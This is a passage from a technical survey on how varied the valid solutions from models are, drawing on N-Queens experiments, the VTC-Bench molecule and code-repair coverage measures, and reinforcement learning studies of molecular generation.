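A model can also end up with one answer per problem without reinforcement learning. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* compares small models trained from scratch on N-Queens, a puzzle in which *N* queens must be placed on an *N* × *N* chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. An 8 × 8 board has 92 complete solutions, and a 10 × 10 board has 724. The researchers removed most of the queens from each solution and trained the models to put them back. One 8 × 8 example has three queens left and three valid completions.

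Some models are deterministic and always give the same output for the same board, while the others make random choices. In the table, accuracy is for one attempt, and coverage is the share of valid completions found in 20 attempts.

| Model | Random? | 8 × 8 accuracy | 8 × 8 coverage | 10 × 10 accuracy | 10 × 10 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | No | 68% | 24% | 50% | 6% |
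| HRM | No | 79% | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| TRM | No | 67% | 23% | 18% | 2% |
| Transformer, one square at a time | Yes | 96% | 85% | 90% | 53% |
| Masked diffusion model | Yes | 96% | 87% | 74% | 47% |
| GRAM | Yes | 99.5% | 90% | 90% | 58% |

HRM and TRM are earlier models that refine an internal state over many steps, and GRAM is the paper's own version with randomness added. A deterministic model can find at most one completion per board, so its coverage must fall as the number of completions grows. On 8 × 8 boards, all three deterministic models in the table were also less accurate when a board had more completions, which is surprising because more right answers should make it easier to find one. GRAM's accuracy stayed level, even with a single attempt.

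The paper attributes this to conflicting training targets. The same board appears several times in the training data, each time with a different correct completion, and a deterministic model has to fit them all with one output.

That can go wrong on a 4 × 4 board, which has two solutions that are mirror images and have no square in common. Suppose a model predicts all the squares at once, and each solution is the target half the time. A confident prediction of either solution is badly wrong in the other half of cases, so the model gets the lowest average error by giving each of the eight squares a 50 per cent chance of a queen. Drawing each square at random from those chances gives 256 equally likely boards, of which two are valid. With three solutions that have no square in common, each square in a solution has a one-in-three chance of a queen. Every square is then more likely to be empty,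 so a model that picks the likelier option for each square places no queens.

GRAM avoids this by adding random noise to its internal state. At each main step, it computes an update $u_t$ and then sets

$$h_t = u_t+\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\mu(u_t),\sigma^2(u_t)\right),$$

where the model learns both the average and the spread of the noise. During training, the noise comes from a second distribution that also depends on the target, so the model can learn to associate different noise with different completions. A KL term keeps the two distributions close, because the target is not available in the test. The noise can then steer all the squares towards the same completion. Randomness by itself was not enough. When the researchers fixed the average of the noise at zero, 8 × 8 accuracy with 20 attempts fell from 100 to 62 per cent.

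The ordinary transformer in the table does nearly as well on coverage without this machinery. It fills in one square at a time, so it can take account of the queens it has already placed and doesn't have to blend two solutions. Language models write their answers in the same way, which is probably why Zhou and Li got more accurate and more varied answers by fine-tuning a model on up to eight solutions per Countdown problem. Training on several solutions to one problem can teach a model that samples to produce the whole range, though it harms a model that can give only one output.

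### The same model with noisier clues

A model that samples its answers can still produce few distinct solutions because of how it was trained. *Noise Your Prompt* (Jung, 2026) trained diffusion language models on N-Queens. These models start with random noise in the squares to be filled and remove it gradually, so each attempt can end differently. During training, a program adds noise to a finished board and the model learns to restore it. The clues, which are the queens already placed, normally stay free of noise throughout. Jung added noise to the clues as well in 80 per cent of the training examples.

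| Board | Accuracy, clean clues | Noised clues | Coverage, clean clues | Noised clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 97.5% | 99.4% | 89.0% | 92.4% |
| 10 × 10 | 86.2% | 98.3% | 50.6% | 73.8% |
| 12 × 12 | 22.7% | 39.6% | 38.6% | 58.8% |

Only the 12 × 12 test has complete solutions that were absent from the training data. On the smaller boards, every test solution also appeared in training with different clues, so a model could have memorised the full boards.

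Accuracy and coverage rose together, so the extra solutions could have come from extra valid boards. To check this, Jung grouped the sets of 20 attempts on the 10 × 10 puzzles by how many were valid, and compared how many different solutions the two models produced within each group. The model trained on noised clues still produced more. Its coverage was 46 per cent higher overall, but it produced only about 14 per cent more valid boards, which also suggests that accuracy isn't the whole explanation. If the extra valid boards were spread evenly over the puzzles, they could have raised coverage by at most 14 per cent.

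But the matching does not equalise the puzzles, so the sets where the clean-clue model got all 20 right may come from boards with fewer solutions.

The two models have the same architecture and differ only in what they saw during training, and neither went through reinforcement learning. A narrow range of answers can therefore arise without RLVR, either because a model can produce only one output, as with the deterministic N-Queens models, or because of how a sampling model was shown its examples.

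It is less clear why noise in the clues helps, and Jung leaves the question open. He suggests that the noise makes the model less dependent on the clues, which leaves room for more varied answers. But when he gave the clues their own noise level, independent of the rest of the board, coverage on 10 × 10 boards was only 51.7 per cent, hardly better than with clean clues.

Jung also used a setting called guidance to make the trained model follow the clues more closely. On 10 × 10 boards, this raised accuracy from 98.4 to 99.2 per cent but lowered coverage from 73.6 to 67.3 per cent.

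## Design tasks whose full answer set is unknown

A chemist might ask a language model for a molecule that weighs between 150 and 250 daltons (the unit of molecular mass). A program can check any answer almost instantly, but far more molecules fit than anyone could list, so solution coverage has no denominator. What one can still count is how many distinct useful results a model finds within a fixed number of attempts. (PantryPlan avoids the problem because each answer is a choice from six ingredients.)

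A count of distinct valid solutions means little by itself when the total number is unknown. Six different structures in twenty attempts could be a tenth of all possible structures or a billionth. The count becomes informative when another model makes the same number of attempts at the same problems and a program groups both models' answers by the same rule.

Le Bronnec and Yokota built a benchmark called VTC-Bench for this kind of comparison. Its measure, validated task coverage (VTC), works in the same way on all five of its tasks. For a problem *x*, a program $\tau_x$ checks each output and returns the set of useful results it contains, which is empty if the output is invalid. The sets from all *k* outputs are then merged, so a repeated result counts once, and a function $u_x$ turns the merged set into a score:

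$$\text{VTC}_x(y_1,\dots,y_k) = u_x\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{k}\tau_x(y_i)\right).$$

For molecules and software repairs, each output contains at most one result and $u_x$ just counts results, so the expected VTC of *k* independent attempts equals distinct@k.

### Six proposals and three structures

In the molecule task, two molecules count as the same if they have the same Bemis–Murcko scaffold. The scaffold is what remains of a molecule when one strips away everything except its rings and the chains of atoms that link them. Suppose the chemist receives these six proposals:

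| Proposal | Weight in daltons | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 180 | One benzene ring |
| Paracetamol | 151 | One benzene ring |
| Biphenyl | 154 | Two benzene rings, joined directly |
| Diphenylmethane | 168 | Two benzene rings, joined through one carbon atom |
| Cholesterol | 387 | Not counted (too heavy) |
| Text with an unclosed ring | – | Not counted (not a molecule) |

Four proposals meet the condition, but aspirin and paracetamol share a scaffold, a single benzene ring, so the count is three. The two failed proposals use up attempts without adding to the count. If a seventh proposal were ibuprofen, which weighs 206 daltons and has the same scaffold, the count would stay at three.

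### The two open-ended tasks

The molecule task has 164 prompts, each of which sets a range for one or two properties, such as weight or the number of rotatable bonds. The model returns one molecule in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, and the chemistry program RDKit checks it. Le Bronnec and Yokota took the ranges from ZINC250k, a collection of about 250,000 drug-like molecules. They required at least 5,000 of those molecules, with at least 1,000 different scaffolds, to satisfy each prompt, but the total number of valid answers is unknown.

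The repair task uses 230 real security vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go projects. The model gets a description of the vulnerability and a fresh copy of the whole project. It can read and edit the code but not run it, and it submits a patch, a record of the lines it changed. A program applies the patch and tests whether the vulnerability is gone. Two passing patches count as the same if they modify the same set of named functions.

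The other three tasks count the types of bug that a model's test inputs expose, the expert diagnoses that its suggestions match, and the parts of a complex question that its chosen passages support. Each problem in these tasks has a fixed target set, so the score is a share of that set rather than a count.

### A different leader after more attempts

Le Bronnec and Yokota tested four models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) on and off. These are the 24 combinations mentioned earlier. On four of the five tasks, the combination that led with one attempt was different from the one that led with the full budget. The table compares these two leaders on molecules, where the full budget is 20 attempts, and on repairs, where it is 10.

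| Task | Model and settings | Valid outputs | Distinct results at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Qwen3.6-27B, thinking, temperature 1.0 | 72.0% | 5.81 |
| Molecules | GLM-4.7, thinking, temperature 1.2 | 65.5% | 6.31 |
| Repairs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking, temperature 1.0 | 58.8% | 1.54 |
| Repairs | GLM-4.7, no thinking, temperature 1.2 | 49.3% | 2.04 |

GLM-4.7 starts behind in both tasks but ends ahead by about half a result per problem. The 95 per cent intervals for that final lead are 0.15 to 0.86 scaffolds for molecules and 0.32 to 0.69 function sets for repairs. They account for the choice of problems but not for the randomness of the outputs.

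GLM-4.7 finds more distinct results than DeepSeek with fewer valid outputs, so higher accuracy cannot explain its lead. Its valid outputs may vary more on each problem, or it may solve some problems that DeepSeek never solves. A repository that only GLM-4.7 repairs adds at least one to its count and nothing to DeepSeek's. The averages do not distinguish between these two explanations.

Even the leading model, GLM-4.7, often repeats scaffolds. It produces about 13 valid molecules in 20 attempts, with only 6.3 distinct scaffolds among them on average. If it chose evenly among 1,000 scaffolds, nearly all 13 molecules would have different ones.

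Choosing a model by its success rate on single attempts can therefore mean finding fewer distinct solutions. On repairs, the five combinations with the highest success rates found 25 per cent fewer function sets on average than the best combination, and none of them was among the top five by coverage. Choosing by the number of textually different patches led to the same 25 per cent shortfall. Nearly every passing patch differs in its text from the others, so this number mostly reflects how often a model passes.

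### What the grouping rules split and merge

The scaffold rule counts aspirin and paracetamol as one result because it ignores the small groups of atoms attached to a ring. These groups can determine what a drug does. Aspirin, for example, reduces blood clotting much more than paracetamol does. The rule counts biphenyl and diphenylmethane as two results because diphenylmethane has one carbon atom between its rings. Adding a second carbon atom there would make another scaffold, so a model could raise its count just by lengthening the link.

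Le Bronnec and Yokota regraded the molecules under a finer rule, which counts every distinct molecule, and a coarser one, which compares only the ring systems and ignores the links. The six proposals above contain four distinct molecules, three scaffolds and two sets of ring systems.

| Model and settings | Molecules | Scaffolds | Ring systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking, temperature 1.0 | 11.40 | 5.81 | 3.90 |
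| GLM-4.7, thinking, temperature 1.2 | 11.05 | 6.31 | 4.56 |

Qwen3.6-27B stays ahead if every molecule counts, but GLM-4.7 leads if only distinct scaffolds or distinct ring systems count. GLM-4.7's lead therefore doesn't come from small changes to the links between rings. The rest of the ranking is less stable, since only two combinations are in the top five by both scaffolds and ring systems.

The rule for patches has similar weaknesses. Suppose a function opens whatever file a user names, including private ones. One patch rejects suspicious names, while another restricts the function to a single folder. These repairs have different side effects, but they count as one because they change the same function. A third patch that makes the same change as the first and also tidies up a neighbouring function counts as a new result. Moving the check into a new helper function can also make a patch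 count as new, because the program may record the added lines as a change outside any function.

A model that tends to edit more functions than necessary could therefore look inventive. This might explain some of GLM-4.7's lead on repairs, which disappears when every textually different patch counts as distinct (4.69 for GLM-4.7 against 5.04 for DeepSeek). But that finer rule rewards trivial edits. Settling the question would require comparing repair strategies, which Le Bronnec and Yokota avoided because it would depend on the judgement of a person or another model.

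### Temperature and thinking

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased the number of distinct repairs for every model, with thinking on or off, by between 6 and 17 per cent. The share of passing patches never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points.

For molecules, the result depended on how much accuracy the model lost. The share of valid molecules from GLM-4.7 without thinking fell from 33 to 27 per cent, and its scaffold count fell from 4.65 to 4.55. DeepSeek without thinking kept its accuracy, and its scaffold count rose from 3.32 to 4.36.

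Thinking had quite different effects on the two tasks. The table compares the settings at temperature 1.0, with thinking off first.

| Model | Valid molecules, off / on | Scaffolds, off / on | Passing patches, off / on | Function sets, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30% / 62% | 4.09 / 4.53 | 58% / 59% | 1.53 / 1.54 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29% / 64% | 4.70 / 6.12 | 49% / 50% | 2.04 / 1.86 |
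| Qwen3.6-27B | 27% / 72% | 3.35 / 5.81 | 51% / 52% | 1.16 / 1.37 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% / 61% | 2.64 / 4.62 | 45% / 47% | 1.22 / 1.31 |

On molecules, thinking at least doubled the share of valid outputs and raised the scaffold count for all four models. Much of the increase in scaffolds comes from producing more valid molecules. DeepSeek produced twice as many valid molecules but only 11 per cent more scaffolds, and its count of ring systems fell from 3.69 to 3.20, so its valid molecules must have become more alike in their rings.

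On repairs, thinking hardly changed the success rate, so its effect on variety is easier to see. With thinking on, GLM-4.7 found 9 per cent fewer function sets and Qwen3.6-27B found 18 per cent more. Across all five tasks, thinking improved the quality of single outputs in 44 of 60 comparisons and improved coverage in 36. In 23 comparisons, quality and coverage moved in opposite directions.

### Showing the model its earlier answers

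In chained generation, the model sees its own earlier outputs but not which of them were valid. Le Bronnec and Yokota compared chains of 20 attempts for molecules and five for repairs with the same number of independent attempts at temperature 1.0.

On molecules, chaining raised the scaffold count of all four models by 23 to 46 per cent when thinking was on. GLM-4.7 went from 6.05 scaffolds to 8.83, although its share of valid molecules fell from 64 to 58 per cent. It can evidently produce many structures that it seldom gives in independent attempts, much as the models in Hou and Tang's puzzles could produce solutions they rarely gave. With thinking off, the gains were smaller for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek, and the scaffold counts of the two Qwen models fell by 16 and 22 per cent. A model may need thinking to compare a new molecule with the earlier ones before it can use the list.

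Chaining lowered the count in all eight comparisons on repairs, by 1 to 30 per cent, while success rates changed by at most about four points. This may be because the attempts in a chain tend to succeed or fail together. If the first patch rests on a misunderstanding of the vulnerability, later patches may repeat it. The overall success rate could then stay the same while fewer repositories got any working repair.

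On the remaining tasks, chaining improved evidence search in all eight comparisons, made diagnosis worse in seven, and left bug finding almost unchanged. Asking for variety this way therefore does not reliably replace independent attempts.

### Design tasks before and after reinforcement learning

Turning thinking on or off does not test the effect of RLVR, because both settings use the same model parameters and differ only in the template around the prompt. If RLVR gave a model a preference for certain scaffolds, turning thinking off would not restore the model from before that training. As with the hosted models on ModeBench, testing the effect of RLVR would require the checkpoints from just before and just after it.

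No published study appears to have counted a language model's distinct valid designs before and after RLVR. The closest is *MolRGen* (Formont, Darrin and colleagues, 2026), which trained Mistral-Small-4 with GRPO to design molecules that bind to a given protein. Mistral-Small-4 is a finished general-purpose model with 128 billion parameters, not a pretrained base model. A program estimates how well each molecule would bind and combines this estimate with other properties into a reward between 0 and 1.

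The main score is the average reward of the best 16 molecules in a set of attempts, with repeats and invalid answers counted as zero. With 16 attempts, training raised the score from 0.32 to 0.45. With 48 attempts, the gain was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.57. The trained model therefore produces more or better distinct molecules per attempt, but its lead over the starting model narrows when both have more attempts.

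The molecules also became more alike. Formont and colleagues measured this with Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The trained model stayed ahead when the limit on similarity between selected molecules was 0.3 or higher, but it lost its advantage under stricter limits. Similarity rose more in the model trained with groups of 16 attempts than in those trained with groups of 4 or 8. That model also made more attempts in total, so group size may not be the cause.

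A smaller experiment found no loss of diversity. In *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation*, Ouyang, Lan and Lin (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ZINC molecules and then trained it with GRPO and a KL penalty. The task was to generate a molecule with a logP between −2.5 and −2.0, where logP measures how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. The success rate rose from 0.46 to 46.91 per cent, while diversity went from 0.887 to 0.893, measured as one minus the average Tanimoto similarity.

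That is evidence against a collapse onto a few molecules, but it doesn't rule out a loss of rarer ones. Even with repeats included, a model that cycled evenly through a hundred unrelated molecules would score only 1 per cent lower than one that never repeated itself. The diversity figures seem to cover all generated molecules, not just the successful ones. If so, almost all the molecules behind the pre-RLVR figure missed the target. Ouyang and colleagues also list GCPN, an older RL method that builds molecules as graphs and is not a language model. It succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time with a diversity of only 0.392.

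*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended programming tasks to compare pretrained base models with models that received later training. Every kind of later training increased both the share of valid outputs and the variety among them, and RL did so more than SFT. Among high-quality outputs alone, preference-tuned models were generally more repetitive than SFT-only models, but their larger number of good outputs outweighed the repetition. The RL stage trained models on preferences rather than automated correctness checks, so the result does not carry over directly to RLVR, but distinct@k has the same accuracy confound.

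Other studies compare RL algorithms but give no count from before training. In *OLEDLM* (2026), 100 outputs from a language model for designing light-emitting molecules included 89 different molecules after GRPO and 99 after PPO, with both runs starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Sinha and colleagues trained small language models that write molecules as text. Dividing each reward by the estimated probability of its molecule, a method called inverse probability scaling (IPS), produced more distinct high-reward molecules within a fixed number of reward calculations.

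The original IPS estimates that probability from how often a molecule appears in the current group of attempts. This fails when there are very many possible answers, because almost every molecule in a group then appears exactly once. IPS then multiplies all rewards by the same number, GRPO's normalisation cancels that number, and the method becomes plain GRPO.

Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, replace the frequency with a calculation. Their policy is not a language model. It builds a molecule step by step from 350 building blocks and 17 types of reaction, and different sequences of steps can lead to the same molecule. If τ now stands for a sequence of steps and *o* for the resulting molecule, then

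$$P(o)=\frac{P(\tau)}{P(\tau\mid o)}.$$

Suppose the policy can reach a molecule by two sequences, one with probability 0.003 and the other with probability 0.001, for a total of 0.004. The first sequence accounts for three quarters of that total, so dividing its probability by its share (0.003 ÷ 0.75) also gives 0.004. The policy provides the sequence's probability, and a second model learns to estimate its share, so a single sampled sequence is enough to estimate the total.

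After training, Sandhu and colleagues drew 50,000 molecules from each policy and repeated the experiment three times. The last column counts scaffolds among molecules with a predicted binding score above 7.

| Training | Distinct molecules | Average score | High-scoring scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 6.54 | 0 |
| GRPO with frequency-based IPS | 17 | 4.68 | 0 |
| RGFN, a generative flow network | 34,744 | 4.19 | 25 |
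| GRPO with MIPS | 45,794 | 4.47 | 149 |

Plain GRPO settled on a single molecule in each run, losing variety without finding an excellent answer, since that molecule scored below 7 on average. Rewards here differ between molecules, which pushes GRPO to concentrate in a way that equal rewards of 1 for every valid answer would not. MIPS found far more high-scoring scaffolds than any other method, but its average molecule scored about two points lower than GRPO's. MIPS therefore suits a chemist who can test thousands of candidates and keep the best, but not one who will make only the first molecule.
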